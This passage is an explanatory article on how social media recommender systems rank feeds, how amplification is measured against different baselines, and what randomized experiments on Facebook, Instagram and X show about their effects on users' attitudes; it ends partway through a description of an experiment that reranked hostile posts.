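# Attributing harms from recommender systems to designers, learned behaviour or user feedback

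## How a feed is ranked and where a harm can enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos, accounts or adverts that each user of an online service sees. Amazon introduced the first widely known large-scale one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies mostly adopted the technique in the 2010s. Before that, a typical feed showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Recommender systems now fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X.

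Critics blame recommender systems for spreading false news, for political hostility, for lost sleep and for distress among teenagers. The cause is often unclear even when the harm is plain. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that such effects come from the interaction between people and software. He therefore thought the two usual claims about YouTube, that its algorithm pushes users into rabbit holes and that users go there of their own accord, were both wrong as stated. He also judged that researchers were far from able to explain the interaction in full. The cause matters in practice because a company can change a setting that it chose, but may not know about a pattern that its software learned from data. If users would have sought out the same material anyway, fixing either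 one will do little.

### From billions of posts to one screen

A large platform cannot score every post for every user each time someone opens the app, so it first narrows the pool. On Instagram's Explore page, as Meta (2023) described it in an engineering post, several sources each pull hundreds of items out of billions. Some sources use simple rules, such as listing trending posts, and others use machine learning. Engineers train two neural networks, one that turns a user into a string of numbers and one that does the same for a post, so that the two strings are close together when the user is likely to engage with the post. (Engagement means the clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time that a platform records.) A light model then thins the pool, and a heavier one ranks the best 100. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in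 June 2026, Facebook's main feed starts with a narrower pool of posts from friends, followed Pages and joined groups, which a light model cuts to about 500. A post that is dropped at this stage cannot reach the user, however well it would have scored later.

For each post that remains, the system estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions. In the notes to the code of its For You feed (May 2026), X lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post. The estimates come from records of how similar people responded to similar posts. They are rough because individual people are hard to predict. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan put the share of recommended posts that users engage with at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems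 do much better in aggregate.

The estimates then have to become a single number by which the system can sort the posts. The usual method is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$, $w_k$ is the weight on that action, and $S$ is the post's score. Unwelcome reactions carry negative weights, so a high predicted chance of a block lowers a post's score. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguished between each $p$, a forecast of what a user will do, and each $w$, the platform's judgment of what that action is worth. They also pointed out that a sum lets one action substitute for another at a fixed rate, so a post unlikely to get replies can make up the difference if it is likely enough to be liked. Companies revise the weights. In August 2026, X published a reply weight of 5.0, replacing the earlier 13.5.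 The inputs also don't all have to be forecasts of clicks. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, the formula for Facebook's short videos includes a score, trained on survey answers, for how well a video will match the viewer's interests.

Rules and further models adjust the result. Meta filters out or demotes Explore posts that look harmful, and it may forbid two posts in a row from the same author. X removes posts by blocked accounts and posts with muted words before scoring, and screens for spam and violence afterwards. *Recommended Selves* (2026) treats the sum of engagement predictions as the core of the algorithm and distinguishes it from a fuller version that also estimates whether an item belongs to a category such as clickbait or low-quality news.

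The platform logs what users do with the feed and retrains its models on that log. Meta can do this every hour for Explore. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations change users' actions, and those actions change later recommendations. The log is also a poor record of taste. People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a click on the first post reflects both the reader's interest and the position the system gave it. The log also contains no responses to posts that the system never showed.

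Some newer systems combine several of these steps into one. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneRec*, presented a model that generates a list of videos directly, much as a language model generates words, and deployed it at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), most generative recommenders still do only the gathering, and a conventional ranker then orders the results. People still decide what an action is worth in the newer designs, but at a different stage. In the shopping recommender of *OneMall* (2026), also at Kuaishou, engineers set by hand the weights that combine predicted clicks and purchases into a reward, then train the generative model to earn more of that reward. Because these weights are used during training, someone who inspects the finished model will not find them written in it.

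### Designers, the trained system and users

Designer choice covers everything that people at the company set: the objective (the quantity they build the system to increase), the weights, the signals, the filters, the defaults and the exceptions. It includes values that nobody picked by hand. Explore has hundreds of adjustable parameters, and Meta's engineers sometimes use an automatic search to set them. The engineers name the parameters to tune, a goal metric and the losses they will tolerate on other metrics. A weight that comes out of such a search is still a designer choice, because people chose the goal and the limits. Designer intent is what those people aimed at or knowingly accepted, and the ranking formula alone does not reveal it.

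Learned behaviour is what the trained system does that no one wrote down as a rule. It arises in the models that gather posts and predict actions. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of Netflix, where users complained that the service seemed to match thumbnails to their race, showing Black users pictures of minor Black characters. Netflix answered that it did not ask members about race. Both accounts could be true, since a model can infer something close to race from viewing history without being instructed to. Learned behaviour is becoming a larger part of recommender systems. X reports that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature from its system and relies on a neural network to work out relevance from each user's history, although the company still sets weights and filters.

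User feedback consists of the user actions that the system logs and learns from, including hiding a post or pressing "show less". It affects the ranking when the model is retrained on the log. But designers decide which actions the system will learn from. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings or surveys because they had far more completed views.

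Other people also shape a user's feed. People who post supply the material and adapt to whatever the ranking rewards; one former social media producer recalled deliberately posting divisive items because they drew comments. Advertisers learn what gets clicks, which is how pictures of earwax and toenail fungus came to fill advertising slots. The system predicts what a user will do next from the behaviour of similar users, and Facebook also takes into account how many of a user's friends liked a post. Someone can therefore see a harmful post without ever having clicked on anything like it.

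### Two posts and one weight

In an invented example of how these contributions combine, posts A and B compete for the top of one user's feed. The system predicts a 0.20 chance that the user will like A and a 0.01 chance that they will reply to it. For B, it predicts a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.06 chance of a reply. (Real probabilities are usually much smaller.) The weight on likes stays at 1 throughout.

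| Reply weight | Predicted chance of a reply to B | Score of A | Score of B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.11 | A |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.23 | tie |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.35 | B |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | A |

With equal weights, A ranks first by a wide margin. If the designers decide that a reply shows more interest than a like and weight it at 5, A scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25 and B scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.35, so B ranks first. The order flips at a reply weight of *w* = 3, where 0.20 + 0.01*w* = 0.05 + 0.06*w*. If the weight stays at 5 but users reply to posts like B only half as often, B's reply prediction falls to 0.03 and its score to 0.20, which puts A first again.

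Suppose that B is an inflammatory falsehood that harms the reader. The company can truthfully say that B came first because people reply to such posts, and a critic can truthfully say that it came first because the company multiplied replies by five. Both claims are counterfactual, meaning that they are about what would have happened if one thing had been different and the rest the same. A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have occurred. The weight and the replies both pass this but-for test. Showing that one was a cause does not clear the other, and the test gives no way to divide the harm between them.

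Whether the weight caused B to win also depends on which alternative weight is considered. If the designers had chosen 4 instead of 5, B would still have won, by 0.29 to 0.24, but with a weight of 1 it would not have. Anyone who claims that the weight caused the result therefore needs to say which other weight the company should have used.

Learned behaviour can affect the same example through the forecast. Suppose users reply to posts like B 3% of the time, but the model predicts 6%. At the true rate, A would have ranked first. The but-for cause of B's ranking is then the model's error, together with the weight that magnified it, and it would be unfair to attribute that ranking to users' replies. The final score would be the same if the 6% were accurate, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the score alone.

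Holding "the rest the same" takes care in a working system. If engineers switch off one of the sources that gather posts, the pool changes, and the later steps have to run again on the new pool. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *FunnelAudit* that an auditor who keeps the old downstream results is examining a feed that the system would never have served. The simple test can also miss contributors. When two sources supply the same post, removing either one alone leaves the post where it was, so neither counts as a but-for cause.

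### Why correlation is not enough

The worked example is easy to analyse because every number is visible and anyone can change one and recalculate. Outsiders usually have much less information, often only a correlation. For example, they may know that the teenagers who spend the most time on an app also report the most distress. The app may be making them unhappy, but unhappy teenagers may equally be turning to the app, or poor sleep may be causing both. Even if the app is to blame, outsiders cannot tell from the correlation whether the harm comes from the ranking, the posts themselves, messages between classmates or time taken away from other activities.

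Personalization makes this worse because the system chooses each person's feed partly based on what they did before. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that if a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old receive different posts, the platform may be responding to their ages or to their different habits, and simply comparing their feeds can't separate the two explanations. Similarly, Li and Gao note that records of how posts spread can establish that false stories travel differently from true ones, but not whether human attention or a feature of the ranking is responsible, because the ranking had already shaped everything in the records.

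A randomized experiment avoids much of this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a feed, which makes the groups alike on average in both measured and unmeasured traits. A later difference too large to be luck must then come from the version they received. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment without the platforms' help in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged, removed or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, and the researchers randomly assigned 9,386 of them to either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives for six months. Such a study measures the effect of replacing one whole ranking with another, so it doesn't show which part of the platform's formula was responsible. Harms to society as a whole are even harder to detect, because they affect all the groups alike.

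Designers, users and a learning system affected one another in an experiment reported by Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. To encourage people to go to bed, a large short-video platform raised the ranking scores of clips in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m., only for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the platform had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched, and that the system learned from their clicks during the campaign to recommend more of these videos. Random assignment provides strong evidence that the campaign raised use. The evidence for why the rise lasted is weaker. The explanation fits the changes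 in what the system later recommended, but the experiment did not randomize whether the system learned from the campaign.

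## Amplification and the baseline it is measured against

The late-night campaign was an experiment on behaviour, in which the platform changed a ranking and measured how long people stayed. Much of the public argument about recommender systems is instead about exposure, and whether an algorithm shows people more falsehoods, more insults or more of one party's politicians than they would otherwise have seen. This is usually called amplification. *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) found that some people use the word to mean only that a platform showed something, and others to mean that it showed something the user had not asked for. Researchers who measure amplification usually mean how much more a kind of content appears under the algorithm than under a baseline, which is an alternative feed used for comparison.

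### Ratios, differences and audiences

Let $r_{\text{alg}}$ be the exposure that some kind of content gets under the algorithm, for example the share of users who see it on a given day, and let $r_{\text{base}}$ be its exposure under the baseline. Amplification can then be a ratio or a difference:

$$A_{\text{ratio}} = \left(\frac{r_{\text{alg}}}{r_{\text{base}}} - 1\right)\times 100\% \qquad\qquad A_{\text{diff}} = r_{\text{alg}} - r_{\text{base}}$$

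Amplification can be measured as the ratio of exposure under the algorithm to exposure under the baseline, or as the difference between them, and the two measures can disagree about what the algorithm amplifies most. Suppose that under the baseline 1 user in 1,000 sees a certain conspiracy theory and 200 in 1,000 see an insult aimed at a politician, and that under the algorithm the numbers are 3 and 300. The conspiracy theory is amplified more by the ratio, since its audience grows by 200% and the insult's by 50%, but the insult is amplified more by the difference, since it gains 100 viewers per 1,000 users and the conspiracy theory gains 2. The ratio is the better guide to how strongly a ranking favours something, and the difference to how many more people it reaches. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) used a difference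 for individual accounts on Twitter, subtracting the number of an account's tweets in chronological timelines from the number in ranked ones.

Measured amplification also depends on whose exposure the researchers count. Amplification for one user compares that person's feed with what a baseline would have given the same person. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) measured it for 463 volunteers. The baseline was everything posted by the accounts each volunteer followed. If Twitter displayed 10% of those posts overall but 15% of the posts from far-left accounts, far-left amplification for that user would be 50%. Centre-left volunteers saw 31% less from the right-leaning accounts they followed than the baseline implied. Centre-right volunteers saw 88% more from followed accounts further to the right than themselves, although this group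 had only 33 volunteers and the plausible range was 31% to 168%. Amplification over a group pools everyone's exposure, so it can combine opposite patterns into a figure that describes almost none of the group's members.

### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter (now X) began to rank its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old chronological feed of posts from followed accounts so that it could check whether its ranking was improving. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, used the same group to study politics in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), comparing it with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. Nearly two million people in the chronological group used the service daily.

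The researchers followed 3,634 accounts of national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States from 1 April to 15 August 2020. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For each party and day, they divided the share of the ranked group who saw at least one tweet from that party's legislators by the corresponding share of the chronological group. They expressed the result as a percentage increase, so 0% meant equal reach and 100% meant that ranking doubled it.

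Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties. In six of the seven countries, it increased the main right-wing party's reach more than the main left-wing party's, and in Germany the difference was too small to rule out chance. The gap was widest in Canada, where reach rose by 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, followed by the United Kingdom, where it rose by 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to a common belief at the time.

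However, when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link between party and amplification. This is possible because politicians share audiences. For example, two parties might each have two politicians, all of whom reach 100 people on chronological feeds and 150 on ranked ones, an individual amplification of 50%. In party P, both politicians reach the same 100 people on chronological feeds but two separate groups of 150 on ranked ones, so the party's reach rises from 100 to 300, or by 200%. In party Q, the politicians' audiences never overlap, so the party's reach rises from 200 to 300, or by 50%. The algorithm therefore favours P when amplification is measured for whole parties, but not when it is measured for individual politicians.

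The results of a second analysis, of tweets that linked to American news articles, depended on whose media bias ratings were used to classify the outlets. Ranking favoured the partisan right slightly over the partisan left under one organization's ratings, while under another's the clearest result was that the partisan left gained relatively little, at 10.5%.

The experiment was very large, but the algorithm still influenced what the chronological group saw. Its members saw posts shared by people with ranked feeds. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the measured effects too small. The chronological group also received Twitter's suggestions of accounts to follow. In addition, Twitter used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the ranked feed changed partly in response to the experiment.

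Huszár and colleagues left the cause of the political gap to later research, though they mentioned that parties use Twitter differently. When Twitter announced the results, it said it had identified what was happening, but that establishing why was "significantly more difficult" because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform.

### What researchers have measured on X since

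Twitter (now X) gives each account both a ranked feed and a chronological one, so outsiders can collect and compare the two. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes an early audit of this kind, in which automated accounts logged in twice a day around the November 2022 midterm elections and saved the first 50 tweets of each feed.

Later results vary with the type of content. Morosini and colleagues, who ran 1,120 accounts with AI agents after the 2024 US election, found that the ranked feed amplified right-leaning posts but did not significantly amplify left-leaning ones. Milli and colleagues' published paper (2025) reports more partisanship and anger in ranked timelines. But *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) reports that the ranked feed contained less news than the chronological one, and from less extreme sources. These findings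 are compatible, since a feed can contain both angrier posts and fewer links to extreme outlets. They do make it risky to say that X's algorithm amplifies "extreme content" without defining "extreme".

Audits also describe feeds that no longer exist. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X changed its code in July 2026 to favour posts from people who follow each other. *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that in the same month the company fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts that users did not follow. An audit made while such a fault was active would have counted its effects as amplification, although nobody had intended them.

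### From "the algorithm amplifies it" to "the platform caused it"

Keller, in *Amplification and Its Discontents*, described a popular argument that platforms are responsible for what they choose to amplify, though not for what users say. Applied to a particular harm, the argument needs four premises.

1. People see more of the harmful content under the algorithm than under the baseline.
2. The baseline shows what people would see if the platform did not interfere.
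3. The extra exposure is therefore the platform's doing, and not that of users or the people who post.
4. The extra exposure caused the harm.

Twitter's experiment shows that good evidence for the first premise is possible, at least when a company keeps a random group of users on another feed. The other premises are harder to defend.

The chronological feed used as a baseline is also a design, and it favours people who post often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models this over a long period, in which the order of posts averages out and a followed account's visibility is proportional to how much it posts. Against a baseline with the same property, Bouchaud and colleagues found that Twitter amplified the quietest tenth of accounts by 162% and cut the exposure of accounts posting more than ten times a day by 22%. One could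 equally say that the baseline over-represented the busy accounts. Chronological feeds are also open to spam, and in Milli and colleagues' data, news outlets dominated them much more than they dominated ranked feeds.

The list of followed accounts is a further problem, because the platform helped to create it. *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Lum and Lazovich, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) shows how much this can matter with a simulation of 100 accounts with identical interests, in which the algorithm gave some accounts an undeserved boost. In each of 50 rounds, every account had a 5% chance of following each account it was shown. Lum and Lazovich then compared the ranked feed with a chronological one. When the boost had been constant, they measured no amplification, because the favoured accounts had already gained extra followers and appeared just as often in the chronological feed.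 If the algorithm had not favoured them before, a large boost would have shown up as about four times the exposure. When the boost had recently shrunk, the favoured accounts looked disadvantaged. Real people don't follow accounts at random, so the size of the error on a real platform is unknown, but the same source of error exists wherever a company recommends accounts to follow.

A different baseline would often give a different answer. Suppose 12 of the 100 posts in a ranked feed are hostile and political. The invented numbers below show how the conclusion about amplification could change with the baseline.

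| Baseline | Hostile posts per 100 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first, from followed accounts | 8 | +50% | +4 |
| Random posts from the whole platform | 3 | +300% | +9 |
| Most popular posts | 16 | −25% | −4 |
| What users say they want | 4 | +200% | +8 |

Each alternative baseline has its own bias. According to *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026), new posts push out older ones under newest-first ranking, while early successes push out newer posts under popularity ranking, in both cases regardless of quality. Popularity also partly reflects luck. In a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, recounted in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), ranking songs by downloads made their success more unequal and less predictable than random order did. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization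 in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) used a "neutral" baseline that had no personalization and no extra reward for highlighting an article but still ranked articles by clicks.

Using stated preferences as the baseline can also change the result. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reported on a study of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. Posts from the accounts they followed reflected their stated values, while the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against those values. One objection is that people don't always know or admit what they want, so this baseline is no more neutral than the others.

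A chronological feed cannot always serve as the baseline. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) describes an audit of X with 120 automated accounts, 30 of which followed nobody, so their feeds of followed accounts would have been empty. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani noted that a list of every new item on YouTube or Spotify would be useless.

The best baseline depends on the decision it will inform. A regulator deciding whether to require a chronological option should compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, however imperfect that baseline is. Someone judging whether a company weighted replies too heavily should compare its ranking with the same ranking using a lower weight on replies.

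In one sense, Twitter caused the extra exposure. It decided to rank its feeds, and the experiment is strong evidence that this decision gave Canadian Conservatives more reach than a chronological feed would have. But *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports a common objection to audits with automated accounts, which is that algorithms largely reflect preferences learned from users, so the results can't be attributed to the algorithm unless the audit controls for user behaviour. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) tried to meet this objection by defining amplification as the effect of changing the algorithm while holding user behaviour constant. They acknowledged that this is difficult because a new algorithm changes what users do.

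Ranking also changes what people post. When Facebook made sensational posts about health and politics less visible, some publishers switched to sensational posts about crime. A short experiment will miss such shifts, and even a long one can miss them. By 2020, politicians had had four years to adapt to Twitter's ranking. If they had learned to write angrier tweets, users with and without ranked timelines would both have seen them, so comparing the two groups would not show that ranking had encouraged the anger. The platform's influence on public debate could therefore be larger than the amplification figure suggests.

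Even when exposure rises a lot, showing harm takes separate evidence of its effect on people, because half a tweet on a screen for half a second may not affect anyone. A post that incites violence can also do harm without any amplification. For plainly harmful material, Lum and Lazovich suggested counting how many people see it, which needs no baseline.

### Several explanations for one figure

Even an accurate figure with a sensible baseline doesn't identify the cause of the amplification, just as the final score didn't in the example of posts A and B. The Canadian gap could have come from a heavy weight on replies, if Conservative tweets drew more of them (designer choice), from a model that overestimated engagement with Conservatives (learned behaviour), or from supporters who liked and shared their politicians' tweets more often (user feedback). The parties' own tactics may have contributed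 in any of these cases. All of them could produce the same two percentages, because the experiment compared a feed that used the weights, the model and users' recorded behaviour with one that used none of them.

In its announcement, Twitter proposed that amplification is a problem when preferential treatment comes from how the algorithm is built rather than how people interact with it. This test is flawed because the company built the algorithm to respond to those interactions and decided how much each kind should count.

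Separating these explanations requires changing one part of the system at a time. Lowering the reply weight should narrow the gap if that weight was responsible, and correcting the model's predictions should narrow it if the model was overestimating engagement. If the predictions were right and Conservatives drew more engagement of every kind, the gap would remain after both changes. A platform can run such tests on its users, but outsiders normally can't. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation based on tweets about the 2024 election, and varied only the rule that combines the predictions. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts linking to unreliable sites, and sometimes increased it. Holding back posts that the system did not expect to draw enough replies and quotes reduced it substantially. This suggests that the additive formula, which the designers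 chose, is more responsible than the particular weights, provided that the simulated users respond to posts as real ones do.

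## What happens to people when the feed is changed

Li and Gao had to assume how their simulated users would react to a different feed. Several teams have studied how real people react by randomly assigning users to different feeds and surveying them afterwards. The results seem inconsistent at first. Taking people off a platform's ranked feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, but putting people on one had a detectable effect, as did moving hostile posts up or down.

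Many of these studies measure affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate a party's members from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

### Facebook and Instagram without their ranking

The best-known null result comes from a study during the 2020 US presidential election by the political scientist Andrew Guess, 16 other academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account from Guess's own university. The team gave a random portion of these users a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

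People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Yet their political knowledge, their positions on issues and their feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly from those of the comparison group.

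Other experiments in the same collaboration had similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut the amount of political news in them, including news from untrustworthy sources, but did not change polarization. It also left people less informed, because more of the reshared material came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes chosen in advance. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that six weeks without political adverts had no detectable effect on polarization, political knowledge or turnout.

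Guess and colleagues concluded in *Science* that algorithms may not be the root cause of rising polarization. Their experiment tested the narrower question of whether existing users' attitudes would change within three months of moving to a chronological feed. The move altered several things at once, and some of these changes may have cancelled each other out. Untrustworthy posts became more common, for example, while uncivil posts on Facebook became rarer. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* also objected to the chronological baseline, arguing that a feed of only friends' original posts would probably have performed very differently. It added that stable political attitudes rarely respond to short-term changes in a product.

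### Emergency changes during the study

Facebook's ranking changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election on 3 November, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, because false claims of voter fraud were spreading. The people who kept the usual ranking therefore saw a temporarily altered version of it for part of the study, and Guess and colleagues' paper did not report this.

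In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Meta data on views of news articles to estimate how much the emergency changes mattered. The untrustworthy share of those views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of that gap, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

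A rough calculation suggests that the gap would have shrunk but not disappeared. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set to 100, the share in the ranked feed is 59.1. Undoing a 24% fall raises that to about 78, so the ranked feed would still have contained about 22% less untrustworthy material. This is only indicative, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, the emergency changes covered only part of the study, and a surge of false election claims may have hidden some of their effect.

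Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues went further, pointing out that the comparison feed changed during the study. The two groups are still comparable, because people were randomly assigned to them and both were studied over the same weeks. But the study estimates the effect of switching people away from the ranking Meta used that autumn, which included emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so their analysis does not show whether people would have become more polarized under Meta's usual ranking.

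### Switching the ranking on and off at X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people switch from a chronological feed to a ranked one, and the reverse. X already offered both feeds, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had used the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the ranked one.

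This produced two experiments. One compared users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked feed with those who kept the chronological feed. The other compared users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological feed with those who kept the ranked feed.

| Attitude at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Effect of switching on | Stayed ranked | Switched off | Effect of switching off |
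|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points | 43.3% | 44.3% | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 points | 23.4% | 22.4% | −1.0 point |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 points | 41.0% | 40.2% | −0.8 points |

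(Some differences do not match the percentages exactly because of rounding.)

Switching on moved all three attitudes in a conservative direction, but the estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for views of Zelensky, for example, is 1.8 to 13 points. Switching off had no effects distinguishable from zero. That experiment had three times as many participants, so a shortage of participants does not explain the result. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarization. The change in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

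Switching on X's ranking changed which accounts people followed. The ranking showed more posts by political activists and conservatives than the chronological feed did, and far fewer by news organizations. By the end, 11.7% of the people who had switched it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off made no such difference, because people kept following the accounts they already followed.

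The researchers also checked what people would see in their chronological feeds at the end of the study. Those who had spent seven weeks with the ranking would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had never switched. Anyone who then turned the ranking off would have kept seeing much of what it had introduced.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Gauthier and colleagues randomized the feed, not the decision to follow someone, and only 599 people supplied copies of their feeds at the end. The two experiments also involved different kinds of people. Because X showed the ranked feed by default, anyone who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the contrast between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off, but people who choose their own feed settings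 may differ in ways the survey missed, such as a stronger desire for control.

### Why switching off can miss an effect

Let $Y(h, c)$ be a person's attitude at the end of a study. Here $h$ is 1 if the person used the ranked feed before the study and 0 if not, and $c$ is 1 if they used it during the study and 0 if not. The whole effect of the ranking on a long-standing user is the difference between having always had it and never having had it, which has two parts:

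$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \underbrace{[\,Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)\,]}_{\text{effect of the current feed}} + \underbrace{[\,Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\,]}_{\text{effect of past use}}$$

An experiment that switches the ranking off for existing users estimates only the first part, because everyone in it has $h = 1$. Suppose the ranking moved a group's opinions by six points years ago and the change lasted. Both arms of the experiment would start and end six points from where they would otherwise have been, so the experiment would show no difference between them.

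Past use of a ranked feed can have lasting effects on which accounts people follow, as it did at X, and on what they believe, since someone who has accepted an argument may not abandon it when the feed changes. In Gauthier and colleagues' results, people who had switched the ranking on for only seven weeks ended up with opinions close to those of people who had used it all along. This fits an early effect that then levels off, but the two groups were not formed at random and may have differed in other ways.

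Gauthier and colleagues saw further support in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, which removes both the followed accounts and the ranking. One experiment, in 2018, found lower polarization among people who left. Another, in 2020, found fewer self-reported votes for Trump among them, though the result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance. But leaving also removes adverts, friends' messages and a way of passing the time, so these studies cannot isolate the role of followed accounts.

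The same reasoning may explain some of the null results at Meta, but it is harder to apply to affective polarization, one of the main outcomes there. At X, affective polarization did not change even when people switched the ranking on, so there was no difference between switching on and switching off for followed accounts to explain. Affective polarization may be slow to change, or the feeds may not affect it much. The null results from Meta are compatible with either a large past effect or none.

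It is also unclear why X's ranking favoured conservative posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that a system built to increase engagement could shift opinions without any political aim, if the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. The experiment cannot show whether anyone at X intended this outcome.

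The formula has changed since 2023 as well. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, who wrote in August 2026 that predicted replies had contributed most to people seeing "ragebait". Bier said the company had since multiplied the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts by 15.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

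A browser extension can rearrange a feed after the platform has sent it and before the user sees it. With this method, researchers can change one kind of content and leave the rest of the platform's ranking in place. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used it on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. (*Science* published the study in 2025.)

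A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, opposition to cooperation between parties and support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment they pushed the hostile posts far down, which reduced exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In a second experiment, with its own control group, they added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

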